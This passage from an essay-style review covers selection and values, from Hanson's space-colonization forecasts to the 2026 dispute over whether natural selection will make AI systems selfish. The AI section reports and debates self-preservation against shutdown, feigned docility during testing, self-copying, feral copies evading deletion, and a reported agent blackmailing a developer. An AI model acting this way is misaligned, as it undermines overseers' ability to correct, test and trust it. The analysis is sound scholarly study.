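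In the 44-doubling example, a type that spends a fifth of its growth on music throughout ends with 1/450 as much as a saver, which could then spend everything on music. While the competition lasts, the saver behaves the same way as a pure maximizer, so selection cannot favor one over the other. As with the warblers that feed whatever begs in their nest, several motives can produce the same behavior, and here that protects the saver's love of music.

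The reply assumes that competition ends. A saver that starts spending too soon falls behind, and one that waits until growth stops must still protect its resources from a maximizer that keeps investing in weapons. The saver's members must also keep wanting music through a long period without any. Assadi notes that people may be unwilling to give up consumption for such distant benefits, and mentions that the essayist Brian Tomasik is more skeptical of the argument.

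### Values copied without error

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman proposed a way to keep those wants fixed in a 2022 paper on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people. According to Assadi, such systems could store complicated values with digital error correction, would not age or die, and could return to an earlier state if their goals drifted. Much of the change in human values comes from one generation replacing another, and that source of change would stop.

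Perfect copying does not stop selection among the types already present, which may include some maximizers. Suppose they start as one in a million and the others give up 20 percent of their growth. The maximizers would catch up after about 100 doublings, but the example of the Sun allows only 44, after which they would still be outnumbered by more than 2,000 to one. Copying without error can therefore protect a population in which maximizers are rare and growth is limited, even without a singleton.

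A mind that learns is harder to keep constant than a file. Bostrom suggested that an upload could appoint a trusted copy of itself to reverse any self-modification that the original would have rejected. But Hanson (2000), in *Re: Moravec article available*, an email to another discussion list, quoted with approval Moravec's claim that "in the long run, survival requires change in directions not of your own choosing". Moravec's reason was that competitors and predators keep improving. If he was right, a mind can safely keep its values fixed only where nobody can exploit them, which again requires secure borders or a common authority.

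### When competition decides the future

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. His historical example is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were sicker and more malnourished than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Most of them would probably not have chosen a farming world.

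Modern societies do many things that seem competitively wasteful. Assadi gives two reasons this may not last. First, incomes are far above subsistence, but they cannot rise forever on limited resources, while populations may keep growing. Second, technology has changed so quickly that the best institutions for one era rarely have time to spread before the next begins. If progress slows, selection will have more time to spread them.

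He argues that an evolutionary future is hard to avoid without a world government, strong voluntary coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, coordinated on a small scale. They limited licenses, assigned fishing spots by lot, moved along one spot each day, and monitored one another without outside enforcement. The Andaman Islanders had a defender's advantage before ships could reach them, because the sea protected them from farming peoples and let them keep their way of life.

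Assadi then turns the three conditions into a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Someone who thinks each of the three conditions is as likely to fail as to hold gets at least 12.5 percent. Someone equally confident in all three would have to be about 78 percent sure of each to get below 1 percent. Assadi offers no estimate of his own, and the calculation leaves out the chance that humanity goes extinct first.

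The bound holds only if competition always produces an evolutionary future when all three conditions are absent. If good traits barely reduce competitiveness, or resources run out after a few dozen doublings, the world could remain competitive and still keep those traits. The right side of the formula would then overstate the risk.

### Hanson's case for competition

Hanson accepts much of the mechanism but does not share Bostrom's dismay. He wrote in 1994 that uploads who made many poor copies of themselves would be choosing this over having one rich copy, just as parents choose children over a life of leisure. He also thought nearly everyone else could gain, because total wealth would rise even as wages fell. In the lawyer example, people who owned shares in the lenders or computer makers would become richer while earning less from work. Those who owned nothing would need help, and he preferred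 taxing uploads to compensate them over banning copying.

This defense depends on who owns what and on whether the copies enjoy their lives. If an upload agrees to be copied because selection has favored minds that agree to almost anything, its consent is weaker evidence that the copy's life is good. Assadi reports that writers on the future disagree about how good life would be in Hanson's scenario.

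More recently Hanson has worried about too little selection. In "Beware Cultural Drift", a 2024 essay in the magazine *Quillette*, he argued that humanity has merged into a few similar cultures that rarely fail, so harmful customs can accumulate, with very low birth rates as one result. He expects small, insular groups with many children to grow until they replace the mainstream, through selection among cultures over human generations.

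Hanson has also raised a problem for the singleton. Firms, legal systems and software tend to decay with age, and competitors normally replace those that do. A world government would have no competitors, so he suspects it would rot. Assadi adds that a world government that lasted a million years before breaking up would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can still support life (about 0.1% of roughly a billion years).

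## Forecasts of selection at the frontier of space colonization

A government on Earth would have little control over colonists who left the solar system at a large fraction of the speed of light. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) worked out how selection would change such colonists after many generations of competing for new stars.

Hanson was writing about the search for other civilizations, where some astronomers had already used selection to predict the opposite of his forecast. Michael Papagiannis argued in 1984 that only civilizations that gave up material growth would survive, so the galaxy would fill with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". Carl Sagan and William Newman thought that aggressive civilizations would destroy themselves before they could spread far. These arguments concern which civilizations last, but a civilization can last indefinitely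 without sending anyone to the frontier, and Hanson asked which ones reach new places first.

### Seeds, oases and the leading edge

In Hanson's model, colonists live at "oases", such as stars, separated by almost empty space. They launch "seeds", craft that can turn an oasis's resources into a new colony, which later launches seeds of its own. Technology no longer improves. Nobody can enforce a claim to an unreached oasis, so the first seed to land keeps it.

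Let R(s) be the resources of a colony that has grown for s years, and let each seed cost C. Some seeds break down or hit dust, so colonists must launch A(x) of them for one, on average, to survive a flight of x light-years. While the oases ahead are empty, each colony founds an average of

G = R(s) / (C × A(x))

new colonies. If seeds fly at speed v, a generation takes s + x/v years, and the lineage advances at an average speed of

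w = x / (s + x/v).

If colonists at the front had a G of 2, they could launch a little earlier or fly a little farther, still more than replace themselves, and pull ahead of everyone else. The front is therefore stable only when its colonists move at the highest average speed that keeps G at 1 or above. At that speed G is exactly 1, so on average one seed from each oasis survives, however many the colony launches.

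In an invented example, a colony can build (s/100)¹⁰ seeds after s years, a seed survives x light-years with probability e^(−x/10), and seeds fly at half the speed of light. Each of these strategies has a G of 1:

| Years at each oasis | Seeds launched | Light-years per flight | Average speed (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 58 | 41 | 17.5% |
| 272 | 22,000 | 100 | 21.2% |
| 600 | 60 million | 179 | 18.7% |

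A colony that leaves early can make only short flights, and one that waits until it has millions of seeds loses more time than its longer flights save. Colonies advance fastest if they stay about 272 years. A lineage that kept half of each oasis's resources for its own enjoyment would do best to stay about 291 years, and would advance 4 percent more slowly. After crossing the 100,000 light-years of the Milky Way, it would be almost 20,000 years behind the leaders.

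The colonists would also put a lot of resources into making seeds tougher. If a new design halved the risk per light-year, one seed in 148 would survive the 100 light-years instead of one in 22,000, so the colony could put up to 148 times as many resources into each seed.

R, C, A and v describe engineering and space. The colonists' tastes, beliefs and moral views are not in the formulas, so the prediction is the same whether a lineage races out of ambition, duty or fear. As with Hanson's uploads, selection does not favor protecting each individual, since the winning strategy in the example destroys all but one of every 22,000 seeds.

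### What the wave leaves behind

Colonists who fall behind the front by bad luck risk arriving at occupied oases. In Hanson's model, they choose a strategy based on the number of seeds they can deliver, the chance of finding an oasis unoccupied, and the value of having a colony at that place and time. Each generation then stays longer before launching. If the toughness of seeds is fixed, each generation also launches more of them, at lower speeds. As good oases become scarce, the colonists settle for poorer ones, but there is a limit to how slowly they are willing to grow.

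Some poor oases therefore stay untouched. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling to ash and leaves the slow-burning trunks. His first abstract, from March 1998, predicted many used-up oases and crashed seeds among almost lifeless regions.

Hanson thought this might fit what astronomers see. A survey of 230 nearby sunlike stars had found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1 percent of each star's light, which is puzzling if civilizations have settled most stars and use what they find there. If collecting starlight is too slow for colonists in a hurry, they might have passed through and left the light uncollected. But the model also predicts a wall of activity at some distance, debris, and a nearby shortage of whatever supports rapid growth. A simpler explanation is that nobody has come this way, and Hanson acknowledged that no known observation is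 puzzling on that view.

He also admitted that he had not modeled slower waves of colonists with different preferences, who might use what the first wave ignored. These colonists could matter a great deal, since a wave moving at 79 percent of the first one's speed covers about half as much volume in the same time.

### When descendants can still coordinate

Hanson returned to the subject ten years later, in a chapter about life a million years from now. Hanson, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, estimated at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants. ("Hardscrapple" means tough and without luxuries.)

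Hanson's result depends on how strongly the colonists coordinate. If a stable central government ensured for a million years that all colonists had nearly the same personality, and each colonist worked to prevent deviations in neighbors and descendants, colonization could be as slow as they liked. This would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Hanson thought the crucial era would begin when competitive interstellar colonization became possible. While the economy near Earth was still growing quickly, later and richer expeditions could overrun anyone who broke the rules. Once growth slowed, colonists who had travelled far and fast enough would be out of reach.

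Without such control, Hanson wrote, his analysis requires personalities that are stable across generations, enough variation among them, and enough generations of colonization. These are close to Lewontin's conditions, plus a requirement about time. He left the colonists' psychology open. They might inherit simple habits, such as launching a fixed number of years after landing, or they might want to win above all else and calculate how. The habits would produce the right average behavior but adjust poorly to local conditions.

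The chapter also argues that a lineage can stay competitive even if it occasionally leaves a few colonists behind at an oasis far from the front, because they take so few resources. Those colonists could easily defend the oasis against later arrivals and resettle its deserted neighbors, so regions behind the front would become lively and full. Because selection at the front acts only weakly against leaving people behind, Hanson considered the way of life in these regions somewhat arbitrary, depending on which colonists happened to stay.

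### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012, Carl Shulman replied to this forecast by arguing that a group can compete first and act on its values later. He imagined two civilizations that begin expanding at about the same time in an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible.

The Eudaimonians would race at almost full speed to the most distant galaxies they could reach, and their probes would carry an extra instruction to turn to welfare afterward. The instruction might add one part in a billion to the enormous store of software, star maps and engineering knowledge that a probe already needs. Since data would make up only a small part of the probe's mass, he suggested that the instruction might slow travel by one part in a trillion. While the Locusts traveled 10 billion light-years,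 the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, much less than the random delays caused by collisions or uneven gaps between stars.

In an endless universe, any penalty would eventually be decisive. If the Locusts and the Eudaimonians started 10 light-years apart, the Locusts would need to travel about 10 trillion light-years to enclose the Eudaimonians. The expansion of the universe puts everything beyond about 15 billion light-years out of reach even at the speed of light, so the Locusts would run out of reachable space long before that. Shulman added that error correction could keep the instruction from mutating on the way.

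Hanson largely agreed in a comment, provided that the Eudaimonians controlled a large share of the initial frontier and had the foresight and self-control to wait. Shulman replied that it is easier to program patience into a probe than to find a patient human.

Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, named the idea that agents can copy whatever strategy their rivals use to gain resources. Joe Carlsmith explained where it might fail in his talk on whether goodness can compete. Racers who would all rather keep the resources have a reason to agree to slow down, but Locusts don't, because they like burning resources. They might destroy a galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster, and Eudaimonians could copy this only by giving up what they were racing for. Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to match such burning only while it increased the resources they would eventually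 have for good lives.

### Does burning more win more?

How much the Locusts gain therefore depends partly on physics. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, analyzed a civilization that can convert mass perfectly into energy. Suppose that it makes a share f of its mass into probes and uses the rest to accelerate them. If c is the speed of light, the probes reach a speed of

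v = c√(1 − f²).

Using 50 percent of the mass as fuel gives 86.6 percent of light speed, using 90 percent gives 99.5 percent, and using 99 percent gives 99.995 percent. Over a billion light-years, ignoring the expansion of the universe, going from 50 to 90 percent fuel saves about 150 million years, and going from 90 to 99 percent saves 5 million more. Even 5 million years would decide who reached a galaxy first among otherwise equal rivals.

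Other limits would probably stop the race earlier. At 87 percent of light speed, interstellar gas heats the front of a probe at 46 kilowatts per square meter. Sandberg calculated that a cube one meter across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7 percent of light speed. A thin needle could go faster, but faster craft also need much more mass for braking.

He concluded that powering the expansion uses a very small part of the resources it reaches. By his figures, one solar system's mass could send about 540 billion metric tons of probes to each of the 10¹⁵ stars in a supercluster at 96 percent of light speed. The largest payload he considered weighed 500 tons. Launching vast numbers of probes could use up any amount of resources, but he thought this rational only where very few probes would survive the trip, or where rivals already at the speed limit launched extra probes for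 a small added chance of winning.

A recent online exchange about short posts by Wei Dai, whom Hanson had thanked for comments on the 1998 paper, discussed the same question. One participant argued that a very small share of resources could send an enormous number of probes at nearly the maximum speed, so burning more resources would not help. Dai replied that the energy needed rises without limit as a probe approaches the speed of light. Another participant answered that adding a few more nines to 99 percent of light speed gives no meaningful advantage, and that by the time settlers could use the matter in between, the frontier would be too far ahead to benefit. Dai conceded that the speed argument was inconclusive and suggested that competitors could instead send more colony ships and warships.

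Dai illustrated this with a small game. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for another. If A spends a and B spends b, A ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b).

When both players spend 0.25, neither can do better by changing strategy. Each gives up half of its original holdings and wins half of the new galaxy, which leaves it with 0.75. If they had agreed to spend almost nothing, each would have had nearly 1.

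The same formula shows why Locusts are a harder problem. If B is a Locust that spends its entire 0.5, A does best to spend about 0.21, which wins it only 29 percent of the new galaxy and leaves it with a total of 0.59. If A also spent its entire 0.5, it would win half of the new galaxy but keep nothing of the old one, for a total of 0.5.

The forecast outcome depends on each extra ship winning a larger share of space. If a few probes are enough to claim a galaxy and the first to arrive can hold it with few resources, sending more gains nothing. Sandberg assumed that owners could hold what they had claimed because they could destroy their resources rather than surrender them. Carlsmith is less sure that defenders in space would have the advantage.

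### How much would be left

In the same exchange, a participant who had once thought Hanson was probably right said he had lowered his confidence to about 30 percent. He pointed out that Hanson's papers give no estimate of the fraction of resources the race would consume. Their results are compatible with a fraction below one millionth. This could happen, for example, if colonists used most of the starlight emitted during the race, because stars keep shining long afterward. A wildfire, Hanson's own comparison, also leaves tree trunks mostly untouched.

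Researchers also disagree about how many generations colonization would take. In the invented example, a lineage crosses the Milky Way in about 1,000 flights, which gives selection many chances to favor the fastest. Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong argued in 2013 that a small part of one solar system could launch probes directly to every reachable galaxy, and that the probes' descendants would then settle the surrounding stars. A lineage that spreads in two steps has too few generations to evolve much. Hanson ruled this out in a 2008 chapter by assuming that no seed can reliably travel a million light-years in one voyage. Whether that is true depends on how much dust lies in the way and how well engineers can protect a probe from it.

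If settlement takes many short steps and nobody coordinates it, selection for speed at the leading edge is hard to avoid, because slower lineages drop out of it. This selection does not determine how much the leading lineages leave behind. Even Sandberg, who expected speed itself to waste little, warned that colonists who left without good ground rules could cause enormous losses, since nobody could enforce rules on them later.

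## The dispute over whether natural selection will make AI systems selfish

Nobody can control the colonists in Hanson's model because nobody can catch them. AI systems mostly run in data centers on Earth, and people still choose which ones to copy. Hendrycks, a computer scientist at the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that people will gradually lose that choice, and that natural selection will then favor AI systems that spread at human expense. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied that selection under human control produces different results from selection in the wild. In 2026 the dispute continued in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences.

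### Hendrycks's four steps

Hendrycks reasons as follows:

1. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, so they can evolve by natural selection.
2. Competition among companies and countries weakens human control over which systems succeed.
3. Natural selection tends to favor selfish conduct.
4. The processes that produce altruism among animals and people will not make AI systems altruistic toward humans.

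Dan Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Some developers may build safe systems, but he expects less scrupulous developers to outcompete them.

Like Dawkins, Hendrycks defines selfishness by its effects, as conduct that spreads one's own information, often at the expense of others. A male lion is selfish in this sense when he kills cubs fathered by another male, because their mother will then mate with him sooner. An AI system that takes over a task and leaves a person without work is often selfish too, whatever its aims. The definition is broad enough to cover a spreadsheet program that replaced clerks and sold well. Hendrycks also writes that selfish systems will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans", but this claim about motives does not follow from his definition. The danger doesn't depend on that claim, since the t-haplotype harms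 mice without any motive.

The claim that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection is the least disputed step. Armies, companies and individuals want different things from AI, so the systems vary, and some attract more users than others. Hendrycks calls heredity "retention" and counts any process that makes later systems resemble earlier ones, such as copying code, reusing training data or imitating a competitor. He gives the example of web browsers. Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and turned to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread into a rival's product. But the design spread because people preferred it, and this didn't require Chrome to have a survival drive.

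### How competition might weaken control

Hendrycks illustrates the step about control with an invented story. One company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents have more options, so they earn more. Supervisors who check an agent's work for months without finding a mistake stop checking, and companies that insist on close supervision fall behind.

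His historical evidence concerns how well engineers understand their systems. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that engineers could inspect. Twenty years later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and its knowledge was much harder to examine. Language models have since acquired abilities that their developers did not plan. Developers accepted less insight into their systems in return for better performance. They still decided which systems to release, but they knew less about them.

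A simple model shows how well they have to choose. Suppose that successive versions of a system inherit a selfish trait that makes them spread faster by a fraction a, because it attracts customers. Suppose also that developers detect and discard a fraction q of the systems that have it. Relative to harmless systems, the selfish ones multiply in each generation by

(1 + a)(1 − q).

Systems with a selfish trait become rarer if the share that developers catch, q, exceeds a/(1 + a), where a is the proportional increase in sales from the trait. If the trait raises sales by 10 percent, developers have to catch only about 9 percent of the systems that have it. If it doubles sales, they have to catch half. Imperfect control can therefore be enough, as long as customers don't reward the trait too strongly and it doesn't become harder to detect.

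Hendrycks expects self-preservation to be among the traits that spread. He compares a system that its owners can easily switch off with one so embedded in their daily operations that they hesitate to switch it off. "By definition", he writes, a system that does not preserve itself is less likely to spread. Like Sutskever's prediction, this claim overlooks that a type that accepts deletion can still outcompete others if people copy it more often. Companies regularly retire an AI model when its successor is ready, and the successor often keeps much of its design.

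### Why altruism might not extend to people

Hendrycks then considers the processes that produce cooperation in nature. Animals and people often help those who can repay them. He expects this to protect humans only while they have something to offer, and notes that people seldom cooperate with ravens. Kinship would make AI systems favor one another. He reverses Hamilton's rule, saying that the ratio of cost to benefit must exceed relatedness, when it must be smaller. The error doesn't affect his conclusion, because no costly act satisfies the correct rule when relatedness is zero. Selection among groups would also favor cooperation within a group of AI systems, but such a group would include people only if they made it more effective.

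He also doubts that intelligent systems will become moral on their own. For that to happen, reason must be able to discover moral truths, those truths must be good for humans when AI systems apply them, and the systems must act on them. The second condition could fail if, for instance, an AI system convinced that it should maximize pleasure replaced people with machines that need less space and energy. If each condition has an 80 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is about 51 percent.

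These arguments concern altruism that arises when nobody is breeding for it. Retrievers are no more closely related to people than wolves are, but they are friendly to people because people chose which dogs had puppies. Hendrycks discusses deliberate incentives, but as a remedy that often fails. In one of his anecdotes, Parisians in 1908 gave a steak to a dog that had pulled a drowning child from the Seine, and the dog began pushing children into the river so that it could rescue them.

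### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they regard these as a minimum that populations satisfy to different degrees. They borrow the idea of a "Darwinian space" from Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), which compares populations on dimensions such as how accurately individuals copy themselves, whether small changes have small effects on fitness, and whether success depends on an individual's own features or on accident. Paradigm cases score high on all of these. Marginal cases fall short in some way, such as an empire that grows without clearly reproducing.

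Boudry and Friederich consider AI development closer to a marginal case of natural selection than a typical one. Mutations in DNA are mostly small and undirected, whereas engineers change AI systems on purpose and sometimes redesign them from scratch. Animals inherit nearly everything from their parents, but companies borrow ideas from competitors, so the family tree of AI systems is tangled. Most importantly, people decide which variants to keep, and they can foresee some of the consequences.

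The argument that AI systems need not become selfish depends mainly on who does the selecting. The tangled family tree of AI systems is weak support for it, because bacteria also pass genes between lineages, and antibiotic resistance spreads faster as a result. Deliberate changes may also speed up adaptation, since a designer can skip most of the useless variants. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the AI researcher Luc Steels calls the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming" for this reason.

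### Dogs, cats and spaniel genes

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Animals that escape human control and breed on their own are feral.

Boudry and Friederich point out that domestication meets Lewontin's conditions as fully as life in the wild, but often produces the opposite traits. Many dogs are meek because owners killed aggressive ones or refused to breed from them. The two philosophers accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of natural selection. He uses a broad meaning, which includes breeding, to show that selection applies to AI, but his conclusion about selfishness relies on a narrower one, selection that nobody directs. They note that he ignored the difference because it has little theoretical importance in biology,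 but reply that it matters a great deal for predicting traits.

The charge is fair against Hendrycks's general claim about selfishness. But he also argues that competition will make humans lose control of selection, and if he is right, his use of the narrower meaning is justified. The disagreement therefore depends on whether humans will lose that control.

The argument that selection will make AI systems selfish can also confuse genes with the animals that carry them. Boudry and Friederich accept that it is not strictly wrong to say that cocker spaniels' genes manipulate breeders into copying them by producing floppy ears, but this explains nothing that the breeders' tastes don't already explain. Replicators are "selfish" in this sense even when they build docile animals. *Evolutionary Pressures*, from Hendrycks's later textbook, the AI Safety Book, overlooks this when it treats information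 as the level at which selection acts on AI systems and infers that selfish behavior will tend to result. But selection also acts on information in honeybees, whose workers die defending the hive.

Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Boudry and Friederich would still consider such systems domesticated, because people would control which ones reproduced. They add that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

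A clever system might pretend to be docile while developers tested it. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would already have to be selfish to do this, so the pretense cannot explain how selfishness began. They also think a Darwinian explanation would need many generations in which systems became slightly more selfish without developers noticing and selecting against it.

Their reply does not cover selfish dispositions that come from training. If some systems acquired such dispositions from their training data, testing could favor the ones that show them least. For example, if developers catch half of the systems with an obvious selfish trait but only a fifth of those with a subtle one, the ratio of subtle to obvious systems grows by a factor of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, in each generation, even if no system knows it is being tested.

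### Markets as breeders

Companies that want safe products may still make dangerous ones if caution puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Boudry and Friederich respond to this argument with examples from other technologies. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear energy now has one of the lowest death rates per unit of energy of any source, although its critics expected competition to erode safety.

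They concede that AI is harder to regulate for two reasons. It has so many uses that nobody can list in advance all the ways it might fail, and engineers understand neural networks far less well than they understand reactors. On the second point, they note that breeders worked for centuries without knowing how inheritance worked. Although some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous, the breeders were still not selecting blindly.

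Another weakness in the comparison with airlines is that passengers share the risk of a crash and can choose another airline, whereas the people an AI system deceives or harms are often not its customers. When researchers trained language models to win simulated customers, the models sold more but also became more deceptive. Markets can therefore favor harmful conduct when the buyer benefits from it or fails to notice it. This problem comes from what people select for, and it can arise even while they fully control copying.

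Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, some would probably resist being switched off. They don't expect the same of systems that improve themselves, because an intelligent system could plan its successors and would not leave them to blind selection. That may be true of one system acting alone, but if several competed, those whose plans favored growth would still outgrow the rest, as in Hanson's forecasts.

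### Drexler's view

Every intelligence people have known arose through biological evolution. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) argues that this has shaped their intuitions about intelligence, and that understanding how AI differs should change what they expect by default. This is a good reason not to infer a machine's motives from an animal's, but it does not address the forecast that AI systems will begin to evolve. It also needs qualifying, because models may pick up evolved habits from human writing, as the agents in the simulated world seem to have done.

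### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

Steels, the Hungarian biologist Viktor Müller and Szathmáry, who had earlier studied how the first replicators grew, published "Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution" in PNAS in April 2026. Its abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The three scientists distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, as with domesticated populations, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment, as with feral populations.

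Szathmáry warned that evolvable AI might replace or dominate humans, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Biologists have also considered a major transition, meaning a change in the kind of thing that evolves, that would join humans and AI systems in a new kind of individual. In earlier major transitions, such as when single cells joined to form animals, things that had reproduced separately came to reproduce together. If an AI system could spread only when its human partner had descendants, selection would favor systems that helped their partners have descendants. No such link exists now, because companies copy AI systems regardless of how many children their users have.

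The April paper's examples of breeding include methods that repeatedly vary and select the instructions people give to models. Tierra is an example of an ecosystem, although Ray kept it inside a virtual computer. The three scientists think that some recent methods are moving from breeding toward ecosystems, and cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks an agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite the agent's code and tests the result. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the program's designers chose the tests. An agent's scores on two sets of programming problems largely determine whether it produces offspring, so the designers are still the breeders.

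Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also doubt that farm animals are a good guide to AI. People bred those animals for things like milk and fur, which do not affect how easy they are to control, but they breed AI systems for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets humans control animals. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. His example shows that ability in one domain does not create a wish to dominate, but it is less reassuring about general ability, because a chess program can only play chess and has no information about its owners.

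### Many selectors

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so anyone with enough computing power can copy and modify it. The April paper says this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for docility, but the people who adapt its model may select for popularity, avoiding content filters or use in attacks. The biologist Rob Brooks writes in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* that every new model adds to the variation that selection could act on.

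Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people with different tastes produced the breeds of dog, and similar differences among the people selecting AI systems make it less likely that the systems will all converge on one selfish type. If criminals breed AI systems for crime, the criminals' aims explain the harm, just as the pursuit of profit explains addictive cigarettes.

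The selection of AI systems is not blind, but people can also select for traits they never notice. Darwin called a mild form of this "unconscious selection", in which people keep the animals they like best without intending to create a breed. Users who share whichever agent finishes the most tasks might also spread a tendency to work around obstacles, including attempts to stop the agent, if the two traits are correlated. That correlation has to be measured, as Lande's equation requires for any pair of traits.

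The cases differ in all three of the features that matter:

| Case | Who controls copying | Where heritable variation arises | What selection favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's successive models | The company | Design changes and training | Test results, sales, compliance with rules |
| Models with published weights | Anyone with enough computing power | Users' changes and combinations | Whatever many different users want |
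| Darwin Gödel Machine | The program, under its designers' rules | A language model's rewrites | Scores on programming tests |
| Tierra | The programs, within limits that Ray set | Random errors | Efficient copying in Ray's memory |
| Feral AI systems (hypothetical) | The systems themselves | Copying errors and self-modification | Spreading and escaping removal |

Researchers have reported that some AI models can copy themselves without human help. For natural selection to act on them, the models must also have heritable differences that affect copying. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry grant that self-copying by current models is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but they think it opens the way to the ecosystem scenario.

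### The letters of July 2026

Boudry answered the April paper in May 2026 with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, published in Quillette. He writes in *What Does AI Want?* that he later condensed the argument into a letter to PNAS. The letter accepts that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but calls the claim that it is close "overstated".

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, begin with the precautionary principle from the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The three conclude that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst. The declaration does not require this, since it limits action to cost-effective measures. The principle also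 concerns how to act under uncertainty, so it can't show how close AI systems are to evolving in the wild.

Their point about testing is stronger. Developers judge a complex system mainly by its behavior, so they can miss catastrophic failures that happen rarely, even when they control every copy. Suppose that a system passes n independent tests without a failure. A failure rate p would produce such a run with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this at 5 percent gives

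p ≈ 3/n.

Even if an AI system passes 10,000 tests without failing, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 is still plausible. At that rate, it would fail 30,000 times if people used it 100 million times. Dog breeders also have difficulty ruling out rare bites, but a dangerous dog can only bite the people near it.

The two sides also disagree about deception. The April paper treats deceptive behavior in current models as evidence against Boudry's reassurance. Boudry attributes most of it to the models' skill at continuing stories, so a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI acts like one. He adds that companies retrain models that deceive, which lowers the fitness of deception. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives a system leverage over people whatever its origin, and cite a March 2026 report that an AI agent had blackmailed a software developer. One incident can show that such behavior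 is possible, but it would be evidence of evolution only if the tendency were also heritable and led to more copies. Boudry's point about retraining suggests that it usually leads to fewer.

Boudry also objected to the April paper's warning of a "Wuhan moment", arguing that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in bats and other animals for a very long time, whereas AI systems have always been under human control. Müller and colleagues accept the difference but say they meant that people knew before the pandemic how new animal diseases reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly.

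### Resistance to removal

The April paper's most distinctive argument is that, if evolving AI systems escape, imperfect attempts to delete them would favor the ones that are hardest to delete. Antibiotics similarly kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply.

Suppose a million feral copies are in circulation and one of them is resistant. Each sweep by defenders deletes 90 percent of ordinary copies but only 50 percent of resistant ones, and the survivors quadruple before the next sweep. In each round of deletion and regrowth, ordinary copies therefore shrink to 40 percent of their previous number, while resistant copies double. After nine rounds, about 260 ordinary copies and, on average, 512 resistant ones remain. The total population has fallen by more than 99.9 percent, but the resistant copies continue to double each round.

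If the sweeps start when there are only 1,000 copies, the chance that even one is resistant is about one in a thousand, and the ordinary copies are likely to be gone after eight or nine sweeps. Control therefore doesn't have to be perfect if it comes early and resistance is rare. Smallpox, which Boudry describes as the only infectious disease humans have eradicated, disappeared even though vaccination never reached everyone.

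Boudry thinks that feral AI will probably appear, by accident or on purpose, and will be hard to eliminate. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and the people who fight them, which has lasted decades without a catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. That comparison would be weaker if AI systems no longer needed people to run power stations and make computer chips. He mentions an exception, the large animals that humans drove to extinction in the late Pleistocene, but he expects well-behaved AI systems to help defend against feral ones.

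A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral animals are not the same as wild ones. Feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. AI systems that escaped after years of selection for helpfulness would likewise start with helpful habits. How long they kept those habits would depend on how much the habits reduced copying and how accurately the systems copied themselves.

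### Measuring whether a system can become a lineage

The April paper calls for central human control over the reproduction of AI systems, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research describes the control its authors want as "absolute and complete". Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, respond that regulators first need a way to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need such control. They propose that assessors examine five properties:

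- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances;
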